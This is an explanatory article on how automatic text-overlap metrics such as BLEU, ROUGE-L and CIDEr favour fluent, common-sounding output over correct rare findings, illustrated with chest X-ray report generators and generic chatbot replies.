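# Evaluation metrics that reward fluent, normal-sounding text over correct rare findings

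## How text-overlap scores work and why the common answer wins

Developers of systems that write radiology reports, summaries of medical notes and conversational replies need to know after every change whether the output has improved. Having experts read the output is slow. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at one summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Developers therefore use automatic evaluation metrics, formulas that compare a system's text (the candidate) with a text that a person wrote for the same input (the reference).

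Most of these formulas measure how closely a text resembles a reference, which is weak evidence of correctness when the references all resemble one another. Suppose nine references in ten state that nothing is wrong. A system that always writes that nothing is wrong matches those nine. It also matches part of the tenth, because a report on a sick patient still contains many normal statements, but it misses the one sentence describing the problem, which the patient's doctor needed.

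Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in radiology. A report generator takes a medical image, usually a chest X-ray, and writes the section in which a radiologist describes each region. A finding is one clinical observation in that section, normal or abnormal. Many reports consist of stock sentences. The sample report in *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a normal heart size, normal contours, clear lungs, and no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air around the lung). *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation* (Liu, Tian and Song, 2023) lists 45 systems and the metrics used to test them. All 45 studies report general language metrics, and only 22 add scores for clinical efficacy.

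### Counting shared words

A text-overlap metric scores the words or word sequences that the candidate shares with the reference. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002 for machine translation. It works on n-grams, meaning sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from one to four, BLEU computes a precision $p_n$: the number of candidate n-grams that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. It clips the count, so that "the the the" earns credit for a single "the" if the reference has only one. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score of a candidate shorter than its reference:

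$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* that of the reference. The formula does not directly measure how much of the reference the candidate covers. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, put this first among BLEU's weaknesses and argued that the brevity penalty does not make up for it. A candidate that replaces a finding with another phrase of the same length incurs no brevity penalty. They also objected to the geometric mean, since one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where that seldom happens, and its value for a single sentence can be meaningless.

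ROUGE, Lin's package for judging summaries, looks at coverage. Its most common variant in report generation, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* words and a candidate of *n* words:

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

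*R* is recall, the share of the reference that the match covers, and *P* is precision, the share of the candidate that it covers. The number β sets their relative importance. With β = 1, the formula becomes the F1 score, which simplifies to 2·LCS/(*m* + *n*). In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, even though it makes the gunman the killer.

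METEOR, Banerjee and Lavie's alternative to BLEU, matches single words by shared stem or synonym as well as by exact form. It combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 10*PR*/(*R* + 9*P*), a mean weighted heavily toward recall, and then subtracts up to half of the score if the matched words are scattered across many separate chunks.

A short example shows how these formulas treat a missed finding. The reference report reads "heart size normal, no pleural effusion, no pneumothorax, small left apical nodule". An apical nodule, one at the top of the lung, can be an early cancer. Candidate A misses it and reads "heart size normal, no pleural effusion, no pneumothorax, lungs clear". Candidate B includes it and reads "cardiac silhouette unremarkable, pleural spaces clear, left apical nodule". A shares its first eight words with the 12-word reference, which gives a recall of 8/12, a precision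 of 8/10 and an F1 of 0.73. B shares only "pleural", "left", "apical" and "nodule", which gives a recall of 4/12, a precision of 4/9 and an F1 of 0.38.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the nodule | no | yes |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| BLEU (n = 1 to 4) | 0.62 | 0 |
| METEOR (exact matches only) | 0.68 | 0.32 |

B has no four-word sequence in common with the reference, hence its BLEU of zero.

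The example combines the effects of missing the nodule and rewording the normal findings. A candidate that copies the reference's first eight words and adds "left apical nodule" scores 0.96 on ROUGE-L. Replacing the nodule with "lungs clear" lowers the score to 0.73, a loss of 0.23. Keeping the nodule but rewording the normal findings as B does lowers it to 0.38, a loss of 0.58. Harmless paraphrase therefore lowers the score more than twice as much as missing the nodule. Real reports are also longer than 12 words, and in a 60-word reference the nodule phrase would make up one-fifteenth of the words.

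These metrics gained acceptance in a different setting, machine translation. Banerjee and Lavie compared them with human scores for seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. BLEU's average score for each system had a correlation of 0.817 with the human average (1 would be perfect), and METEOR's had a correlation of 0.964. Seven systems is a small sample, but the ranking was good enough to use. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation fell to 0.331. A metric can therefore rank whole systems well but score individual texts poorly, which is a problem when the fault is in a single text, as with a missed nodule.

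### Rarer phrases and similar meanings

CIDEr, a metric for image captions, gives rarer phrases more weight. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, multiply the frequency of each n-gram in a text by its inverse document frequency, or idf:

$$\text{idf}(k) = \log\frac{N}{N_k}$$

CIDEr weights each n-gram *k* by its inverse document frequency (idf), $\ln(N/N_k)$, where *N* is the number of images in the test set and $N_k$ is the number whose references contain *k*. In a set of 1,000 images, a phrase found in the references of 800 has an idf of 0.22, while one found in the references of 10 has an idf of 4.6, about twenty times as much. For each n-gram length from one to four, CIDEr treats the weighted counts of each text as a vector and computes the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and each reference's. It then averages the results over the references and the four lengths.

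Such weighting can reverse the order of the two candidates above. If each of the eight normal words in the reference counts as 1, each word of "small left apical nodule" counts as *w*, and only recall is scored, then A gets 8/(8 + 4*w*) and B gets (1 + 3*w*)/(8 + 4*w*), so B overtakes A once *w* exceeds 7/3. But rarity only approximates importance. A harmless anatomical variant can be as rare in the references as a tumor, and an unusual phrase can be rarer than either. The word "no" reverses the meaning of whatever follows, but its idf is close to zero because it occurs in nearly every report.

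CIDEr's aim is also poorly suited to rare facts. Vedantam and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image, and remarked that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". They collected 50 descriptions per image and asked the writers for descriptions that others would be likely to give. Lin likewise considered it an advantage that ROUGE gives more weight to words shared by several references. This is a sensible target for a photograph of a cow in a field, where a detail that only one writer in fifty mentions is probably a whim. But an X-ray usually has only one reference report, and a detail that rarely appears in reports may be the diagnosis.

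BERTScore is an embedding metric: it compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, started from a failure of the older metrics. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore passes each text through a language model, which turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

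$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(u_i, v_j)$$

In these formulas, $u_1$ to $u_m$ are the token vectors of the reference, $v_1$ to $v_n$ are those of the candidate, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. F1 combines precision and recall as before, and an optional version weights tokens by idf.

This should help candidate B, whose "cardiac silhouette unremarkable" means much the same as "heart size normal". It does less to penalize candidate A's omission. The unweighted formula averages over tokens, so "nodule" counts as much as "size". A reference token with no counterpart is also still scored by its similarity to the nearest available token, so leaving something out lowers the score less than it would under exact matching. Raw scores therefore stay in a narrow band. Zhang and colleagues rescale them against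 randomly paired sentences to make the numbers more readable, without changing the ranking of systems.

### Counting findings instead of words

Clinical metrics extract the medical content of both texts and compare that. They borrow the statistics of classification. For a given finding, a true positive (TP) is a case where candidate and reference both assert it. A false positive (FP) is an unsupported finding, which the candidate asserts and the reference does not, and a false negative (FN) is an omission. Then:

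$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Prevalence is the share of cases in which a finding is present. When prevalence is low, accuracy is misleading. If 2% of 1,000 patients have a finding, a classifier that always answers "absent" is correct for 980 of them, so its accuracy is 98%. But it misses all 20 patients who have the finding, so its recall is zero.

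The same distortion occurs when a test averages over several categories. A micro-average pools all the counts before computing the score, so common categories dominate it. A macro-average computes a score for each category and then averages those scores, giving rare and common categories equal weight. For the always-absent classifier, whose two categories are "present" and "absent", micro-averaged recall is 98% and macro-averaged recall is 50%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a less extreme example, with 100 observations in three classes. The micro-average is 80.0% for precision, recall and F1. Recall for the weakest class is 50.0%, which pulls the macro-average down to 74.4%.

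Macro-averages still depend somewhat on how common each class is. The precision for one class depends on how many cases from other classes the system mislabels as that class, and that number changes with the size of those other classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that macro precision therefore shifts with prevalence, which makes it harder to compare scores from, say, a screening clinic and an intensive care unit.

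To judge a metric, researchers check whether it ranks texts or systems as human experts do. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items and asks whether the metric and the humans put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If the metric agrees with the experts on 36 and disagrees on 9, tau is 0.6. Without ties, tau is twice the share of pairs in the right order, minus one, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) points out. A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and −1 is a complete reversal. The variants of tau differ mainly in how they treat ties, according to *Ties Matter* (2023). Tau-b allows for ties in both the metric's scores and the experts' ratings, which suits radiology, where experts often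 count the same small number of errors in two reports.

When experts count errors, a good metric has a negative tau, because higher scores should go with fewer errors. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark errors in 624 machine-written texts. Across all the texts, tau-b between the score and the number of clinically significant errors was −0.038 for ROUGE, −0.027 for BERTScore and +0.034 for BLEU, none of them distinguishable from zero. Among the three candidate texts for the same image, the relation was real but weak, at −0.160 for BERTScore and −0.153 for BLEU.

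### The incentive to write the normal sentence

The preference for common statements follows from the arithmetic of overlap, and a simple model is enough to derive it. Consider one slot in a report, where the radiologist writes either a normal sentence or an abnormal one. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is present, given what the system can tell from the image. Both sentences have *L* words and share *s* of them. The right choice matches all *L* words of the reference, and the wrong one matches *s*. The expected number of matched words is then:

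$$E[\text{normal}] = (1-p)L + ps, \qquad E[\text{abnormal}] = pL + (1-p)s$$

$$E[\text{normal}] - E[\text{abnormal}] = (1-2p)(L-s)$$

The normal sentence matches more words on average whenever *p*, the probability of the abnormality, is below one half. With three-word sentences that share one word, and a 10% chance of a nodule, the normal sentence matches 2.8 words on average and the abnormal one 1.2. Because the two sentences are equally long, choosing between them does not change the denominator of ROUGE-L's F1, so the expected score also favors the normal sentence. The formula has no term for harm, so the threshold is one half for both a lung cancer and a healed rib fracture.

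A doctor's decision has a different structure. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Mentioning the finding has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Mentioning it is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule, in which correct answers may also carry a loss. He pointed out that acting on the less probable possibility can be the best choice. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

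When the chance of a nodule is between 4.8% and 50%, the two rules conflict. The normal sentence has the higher expected score, but mentioning a possible nodule is better for patients. Take 1,000 patients who each have a 10% chance of a nodule, and count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 20. Mentioning a possible nodule in every report causes 900 false alarms, or 900 units of harm. Writing the normal sentence in every report causes 100 misses, or 2,000 units. The normal sentence does more than twice as much harm, yet it correctly matches nine times as many references.

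The threshold of one half predates text generation. Elkan observed that standard learning algorithms, which aim for accuracy, apply it implicitly. He also observed that when all classes but one are rare, a common decision-tree program often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, added that this is often correct if the goal is accuracy and the test data have the same mix of cases as the training data. On their account, the problem is the goal, and a better algorithm with the same goal would not fix it.

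### What the derivation assumes

The probability *p* is specific to one patient's image and can differ greatly from the prevalence. When a system detects an unmistakable nodule, *p* is close to 1 and overlap scores correctly favor the abnormal sentence. The conflict arises in doubtful cases, such as faint or small abnormalities, and with systems that read images badly. A system that ignores the image can rely only on the prevalence, so it scores best by giving every patient the same normal report. Researchers have tried this strategy on chest X-rays.

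Assuming equal sentence lengths keeps the algebra short, but assuming fixed wording affects the result more. Radiologists tend to state normal findings in stock phrases, while their descriptions of abnormal ones vary with size, location and degree of doubt. Suppose a correct normal sentence matches its reference in full, a correct abnormal sentence matches only half of its words, and a wrong sentence matches nothing. The normal sentence then has the higher expected overlap until *p* reaches two thirds, so the model with equal matches probably understates the incentive to write the normal sentence.

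Weighting words by rarity lowers the threshold for reporting the abnormal finding. In a score that adds up the weights of the matched words, the threshold becomes $w_n/(w_n+w_a)$, where $w_n$ is the weight of the normal words and $w_a$ that of the abnormal ones. With the two idf values from the CIDEr illustration, 0.22 and 4.6, the threshold is 4.6%, close to the 4.8% that comes from treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. This is a coincidence, because idf would give the same threshold for any equally rare phrase, however harmful or harmless a miss would be. Metrics that weight errors by clinical severity account for that harm explicitly.

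The cost rule simplifies by assuming that a miss has the same cost for every patient and that correct answers have no cost. It also needs a reliable *p*, and many classifiers estimate probabilities poorly. Ling and Sheng describe a workaround for systems that still rank patients correctly by risk, in which developers search for the threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out cases. The rule also leaves out a radiologist's option to write "possible nodule" and recommend another scan.

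### The test score and the training objective

BLEU and ROUGE are used for testing, and most report generators are not trained on them. In the usual training procedure, described by Liu and colleagues, the model reads the image and the reference report up to some point, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the radiologist actually wrote. This objective, called cross-entropy, does not in itself favor omitting rare findings. If one in ten patients with a certain kind of image has a nodule, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving the nodule sentence a probability of 10%.

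The rare finding disappears at the next step, when the model generates the report. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the model selects the most probable token each time, so a sentence with a probability of 10% never appears. Varied wording can also remove a likely finding. If a model assigns a nodule a 60% probability, divided equally among sentences that begin with "small", "tiny" and "subtle", each of those openings has 20% and "no" has 40%. The model then writes that there is no nodule, even though it gave a nodule the higher probability. Generating text this way produces the common answer even if nobody computes a BLEU score.

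The test score influences a model indirectly when developers use it to choose among versions and settings, and directly when they train the model to maximize it. The derivation above describes that direct training. Vedantam and colleagues warned that optimizing for a metric can produce sentences that score high but that human judges find poor. They proposed a modified metric, CIDEr-D, which clips repeated n-grams and penalizes candidates whose length differs from the reference's. These changes discourage padding and repetition, but they don't penalize a normal-sounding sentence of ordinary length that appears only once.

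## One normal report for every chest X-ray

Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, tested how well a report generator can score without looking at the image. They used IU X-ray, a public collection from Indiana University with 7,470 chest X-ray images and 3,955 reports. About 76% of the sentences in those reports describe no abnormality. The researchers combined some of the most common of these sentences into a single report of a healthy chest and submitted it for every patient.

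Their four other baselines were nearly as crude. One returned a random report from the training set, and another returned the report of the most similar training image. The third strung together common sentences in random order, and the fourth did the same with common words. For comparison, the researchers used the published scores of four models: TieNet, KERP, a model by Xue and Huang, and the model from *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019). BLEU in the table averages four versions of the score, which count sequences of up to one, two, three and four words.

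| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Label accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.225 | 0.359 | 1.490 | 0.916 | – |
| TieNet | 0.182 | 0.311 | 1.335 | 0.902 | – |
| KERP | 0.298 | 0.339 | 0.280 | – | – |
| Xue and Huang | 0.310 | 0.380 | – | – | – |
| Same normal report for everyone | 0.289 | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
| Random report | 0.188 | 0.264 | 0.112 | 0.894 | 0.508 |
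| 50 common words, random order | 0.124 | 0.224 | 0.075 | 0.835 | 0.509 |

The fixed report beat two of the four models on BLEU and came close to the other two. Even a random patient's report scored slightly above TieNet. The jumble of common words scored almost zero on longer sequences, but it scored 0.375 on single words, while Liu and colleagues' model scored 0.369.

The last two columns come from the CheXpert labeler, a program that uses hand-written rules to identify which of 14 categories, mostly diseases, a report describes as present. Label accuracy is the share of correct labels, averaged over the categories. The fixed report reached 0.915 because most patients do not have most of the diseases. Liu and colleagues had already calculated that answering "negative" every time yields 0.911 on this dataset. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random patient with a disease above a random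 patient without it, with a tie counting as half. The fixed report ties every pair of patients, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

The published papers gave no AUC, so the table does not show that their models were guessing. Pino and colleagues also trained two image-reading networks, which had AUCs of 0.505 and 0.508. The team did not determine whether the published models were clinically poor or the metrics could not distinguish good models from bad ones.

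In one of their examples, the radiologist described an enlarged heart, overinflated lungs with flattened diaphragms, and no pneumothorax or pleural effusion. In the fixed report, the heart was normal and the lungs were clear, and the last sentence matched the radiologist's word for word. Two of the fixed report's three sentences were false, yet it scored 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L. Counting full stops as words, the radiologist's report has 23 words and the fixed report has 21, and they share 15 in the same order. Nine of those 15 are in the two false sentences, which begin like the radiologist's ("the cardiac silhouette is", "the lungs are") and differ only where the diagnosis starts.

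### Why CIDEr ranked the models differently

Two of the published models scored far higher than the fixed report on CIDEr-D, at 1.490 and 1.335 against 0.293. Rarity weighting explains part of this gap, since the fixed report mostly matches common phrases, which get full credit on BLEU but very little on CIDEr-D. Liu and colleagues had also trained their model to raise its CIDEr-D score. After ordinary training, they used reinforcement learning with CIDEr-D as the reward, so the model generated whole reports and became more likely to write those that scored high.

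Rarity weighting is probably not the whole explanation, however. KERP scored 0.280, slightly below the fixed report. Both high scores come from one paper by Liu and colleagues, who re-implemented TieNet themselves, and scores in that paper are generally high. Their nearest-neighbor baseline scored 0.728 on this dataset, while that of Pino and colleagues scored 0.230. In *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021) found the same discrepancy with another model, which scored 0.396 in their work and 1.276 in the earlier paper. Its other scores agreed, and they could not explain the difference.

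Comparisons within Liu and colleagues' paper avoid this problem. They included a language model that never saw the image. It scored 0.747 on CIDEr-D, about half as much as TieNet (1.334) and their own model trained on CIDEr-D (1.490). Their ROUGE-L scores were much closer, at 0.291, 0.311 and 0.359. CIDEr-D therefore separated the models that used the image from the one that did not. But it did not track label accuracy, which was 0.914 for the image-blind model, 0.902 for TieNet and 0.916 for their own model.

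The result was similar on MIMIC-CXR, a much larger collection from a Boston hospital with more sick patients. The model trained on CIDEr-D had the highest CIDEr-D score, 1.153, but its label accuracy was 0.834, barely above the 0.828 from answering "negative" every time. When Liu and colleagues instead rewarded agreement with the reference report's labels, accuracy rose to 0.868, but macro-averaged recall was only 0.126, compared with 0.209 for the model trained on CIDEr-D. The researchers attributed the low recall to their reward, which favored accuracy.

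Rarity weighting also failed in *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared randomly chosen reports, nearest-neighbor reports, neural networks and n-gram language models, which choose each word based on the few words before it. Random but grammatical clinical sentences scored higher than the n-gram text on both BLEU and CIDEr, even though the n-gram text was more clinically accurate. This is probably because sentences from real reports contain long stock phrases intact. The more sophisticated models still did best on both the text scores and clinical correctness.

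### Shuffling the reports

Babar and colleagues asked whether the models themselves were at fault, a question Pino and colleagues had left open. They tested three encoder-decoder models, in which one network converts the image into numbers and a second writes text from them. Show, Attend and Tell is a general image captioner, MRA writes radiology reports sentence by sentence, and CDGPT2 adapts the language model GPT-2. They used 2,775 IU X-ray cases, held out 250 for testing, and averaged the results over five such random splits.

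As a baseline, the researchers searched the training set for the report with the best average BLEU-4 score, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, and used it as the report for every test patient. They also shuffled each model's output so that every patient was assigned a report the model had written for another patient. Shuffling removes only the connection between the text and the image, so if a model reads images well, its scores should drop sharply.

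| | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.105 | 0.330 | 0.870 |
| – shuffled | 0.088 | 0.290 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.874 |
| – shuffled | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.324 | 0.863 |
| – shuffled | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.854 |
| One fixed report for everyone | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.910 |

Most scores fell slightly, and the only statistically significant drop was CDGPT2's on ROUGE. With 250 test patients, the experiment could have missed a small contribution from the image, so it does not prove that the models ignored it. It does show that another patient's report scored almost as well on these metrics as the patient's own.

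The researchers had picked the fixed report for its BLEU-4 score, which gave it an advantage on that metric but does not explain its lead in label accuracy. More surprisingly, it also beat the three models on abnormal cases, scoring 0.112 on BLEU-4 against their 0.062 to 0.109, and 0.905 on label accuracy against their 0.853 to 0.862. Babar and colleagues attribute this to the standard form of the reports, which nearly always cover the heart, the lungs and the bones, while a patient rarely has something wrong in all three.

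A second baseline exploited BLEU further. It strung together the most frequent words in the training reports, using the most frequent word pairs to order them. The resulting text was ungrammatical and meaningless, and its label accuracy was only 0.743, but it had the highest single-word BLEU (0.508) and METEOR (0.213) scores in the comparison.

Neither experiment shows which findings the models left out. A companion study, *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated radiology reports of chest X-rays* (Babar, van Laarhoven and colleagues, 2021), examined this using the diagnostic tags that accompany each IU X-ray report. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the tags from the radiologists' wording, then applied it to reports generated by Show, Attend and Tell and MRA. They scored each report by the F1 between its predicted and true tags, which averaged 0.88 for the tag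 "Normal" and 0.27 for the other tags. For less frequent tags, the classifier performed reasonably on the radiologists' reports but never predicted them from the generated ones. The failure therefore lay mainly with the report generators, which did not write the sentences that would have revealed a rare condition.

BLEU correlated only weakly with this tag score. In one example, the generated report matched most of the reference but omitted "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart). Its BLEU score was high, but its tag score was zero.

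Chest X-ray models have become much better since these results. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. On MIMIC-CXR, the best of them conveyed 49% of the clinically significant findings, compared with 13% for a fixed normal report. On IU X-ray, however, no model made significantly fewer serious errors than the fixed report.

### Correct findings in fixed sentences

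BLEU and ROUGE-L can score a false report above a correct one because of its wording. *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the reference report describes a mildly enlarged heart and a small pneumothorax on the right. A candidate that denies both findings in nearly the same words scores 0.493 on BLEU and 0.715 on ROUGE-L. A correct candidate, "Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax on right lung.", scores only 0.075 and 0.289. The F1 computed from CheXpert labels is 0 for the false report and 1 for the correct one.

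They then built a system that writes in this plain way. An image classifier decides whether each of 13 abnormalities is present. The researchers had prepared two sentences for each abnormality, such as "No pleural effusion" and "Pleural effusion is seen", and the system joins the 13 that apply. A second version replaces groups of normal sentences with phrases that radiologists commonly use. For example, if the classifier finds nothing wrong with the lungs, this version writes "The lungs are clear" instead of ruling out each lung disease separately.

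| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IU X-ray** | | | | |
| Same normal report for everyone | 0.297 | 0.366 | 0.307 | 0.038 |
| Separate sentences | 0.167 | 0.282 | 0.030 | 0.239 |
| Common phrases | 0.273 | 0.352 | 0.249 | 0.239 |
| **MIMIC-CXR** | | | | |
| Same normal report for everyone | 0.137 | 0.201 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| Separate sentences | 0.080 | 0.151 | 0.026 | 0.428 |
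| Common phrases | 0.094 | 0.185 | 0.238 | 0.428 |

The system's macro-averaged label F1 was about six times the fixed report's on IU X-ray and twenty times on MIMIC-CXR, yet both versions of the system had lower BLEU and ROUGE-L scores than the fixed report on both datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, the published models in the comparison had label F1 scores of at most 0.276 and BLEU scores of 0.184 to 0.257, roughly two to three times the 0.094 BLEU score of the system's better-phrased version.

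The two versions make the same decisions about every patient, so any difference in their scores comes from wording alone. On IU X-ray, switching to common phrases raised BLEU by 63% and CIDEr-D eightfold without changing any diagnosis. CIDEr-D's rarity weighting should reduce the reward for common phrases, but the reduction was evidently too small to offset the gain from matching the radiologists' usual wording.

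MIRQI, a clinical metric that labels 20 abnormalities and also accounts for details such as location and size, separated the system from the fixed report less clearly on IU X-ray. The fixed report had an F1 of 0.469 and the system had 0.529. On MIMIC-CXR, where fewer patients are healthy, the fixed report scored 0.163 and the system scored 0.668.

The system's lead in label F1 is also partly due to its design. It detects exactly the abnormalities that the CheXpert labeler covers, and its classifier was trained on that labeler's output. Even so, it was far from reliable at detecting them, with an average recall of 0.357 on IU X-ray and 0.531 on MIMIC-CXR. It also could not report an abnormality's location or size, which a doctor needs but the CheXpert labels ignore.

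Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav (2023), in *Replace and Report*, addressed that last weakness by using fixed sentences only for normal findings. Their system starts from a normal report with 23 sentences of findings, predicts descriptive tags from the image, and uses a language model to turn the tags into a description of the abnormalities. A second model then identifies which normal sentences the description should replace. For example, if the description mentions an enlarged heart and a large hernia, the system removes the sentences stating that the heart size is normal and that there is no hernia.

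## Generic replies in dialogue

Early neural chatbots answered many different messages with "I don't know". The reply is grammatical and fits almost any question, but it gives the user little information. It resembles the normal report that fits most chest X-rays, except that it is rare in the reference replies. Only 0.45% of the sentences in one large collection of movie subtitles contain "I don't know". A metric that compares each reply with a reference is therefore unlikely to reward it. Most of the evidence suggests that generic replies come from how the models learn and choose a reply rather than from the metric.

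### Why "I don't know" comes out on top

The subtitle figure comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* by Li, Galley and colleagues (2015). They trained a network on 20 million pairs of consecutive subtitle lines, treating the second line of each pair as a reply to the first. They then listed the network's most likely replies to some simple questions. The table gives each reply's average log-probability per word, where a number closer to zero means a more likely reply.

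| Question | "I don't know." | A specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | −0.91 | −1.55 ("My name is Robert.") |
| How old are you? | −0.79 | −1.64 ("Twenty-five.") |
| What are you doing? | −0.86 | −1.09 ("I'm going home.") |

For the first question, these averages correspond to a probability of about 40% per word for "I don't know" and 21% for "My name is Robert".

Li and colleagues attribute this partly to frequency, since each specific reply is much rarer in the data than the generic one. The probability of a specific answer is also split among "Robert", "John" and every other name, so "I don't know" can rank above each of them. The differently worded nodule sentences in radiology split probability in the same way.

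Searching more thoroughly for the most likely reply made the output blander. On Twitter conversations, a system that took the most likely word at each step produced more varied text than one that tracked 200 partial replies and returned the best. The ratio of different word pairs to words generated was 0.148 for the simple search and 0.107 for the thorough one. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the subtitle model's replies.

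### Subtracting a reply's general likelihood

The standard system picks the reply *T* with the highest probability given the message *S*. Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message:

$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T\mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

Here $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the score measures how much the message raises the probability of the reply.

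The question "What is your name?" shows the effect. The log-probabilities given the message are the published values in the table above, and the general log-probabilities are assumed for this example.

| | "I don't know." | "My name is Robert." |
|---|---|---|
| log *p*(*T* given *S*) | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| log *p*(*T*), assumed | −1.00 | −2.60 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.25 |

The question barely changes the probability of "I don't know", but it makes "My name is Robert" much more likely. With these numbers, the specific reply scores higher when λ exceeds 0.4. The formula rewards a reply for being specific to the message, even if the reply is false or makes no sense. In the researchers' own test, "Blue!" was the top reply to this question.

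Ungrammatical text also has a low general probability, so the subtraction can favor gibberish. Li and colleagues' first remedy was to penalize only the opening words of a reply, which largely determine the rest. Their second was to rewrite the score using Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{score}(T) = (1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S) + \lambda \log p(S\mid T)$$

In this version, the standard network generates a long list of replies, and a second network estimates how well each one predicts the message. "I don't know" could follow almost anything, so it predicts the message badly and ranks lower on the list. Both versions leave the original network's training unchanged and affect only which reply the system picks.

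These changes raised BLEU, but they should have lowered it if BLEU rewarded generic replies. On Twitter, reranking the list raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and the ratio of distinct word pairs from 0.107 to 0.270. With the subtitle model, penalizing the opening words raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74. Human judges also preferred the reranked Twitter replies by a modest margin, although they were instructed to favor specific ones.

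Two choices made a rise in BLEU more likely. The researchers set λ to the value that gave the best BLEU on separate development data, and the Twitter test set was selected partly for interesting replies, which puts dull ones at a disadvantage. The second choice does not affect the subtitle model, which they tested on lines from movie scripts.

### Comparing "I don't know" with the training reply

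A chatbot may say "I don't know" because no better reply is likely or because it has learned its training data badly. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, devised a test that helps to separate these explanations. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs. For each message in the training data, the test compares the model's probabilities for "I don't know" and for the reference reply, adjusted for length. Since the model was trained on the reference reply, it should usually give that reply the higher probability.

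The study used DailyDialog, a collection of about 80,000 turns of everyday conversation for learners of English. The baseline model ranked "I don't know" above the reference reply for 71.5% of the training messages. This fell to 4.7% with the best settings found in a search over training settings, including the vocabulary size, the learning rate and the strength of techniques that discourage overfitting. Without the new settings, an earlier remedy that removes the most generic exchanges from the training data reduced the figure only to 62.1%.

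Much of the problem disappeared when the same kind of network learned its data better, so the training objective does not by itself cause the "I don't know" replies. But ranking the training replies correctly did little to make the chatbot more interesting. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave the baseline 2.6 for interestingness and the tuned model 2.7, compared with 4.0 for human replies.

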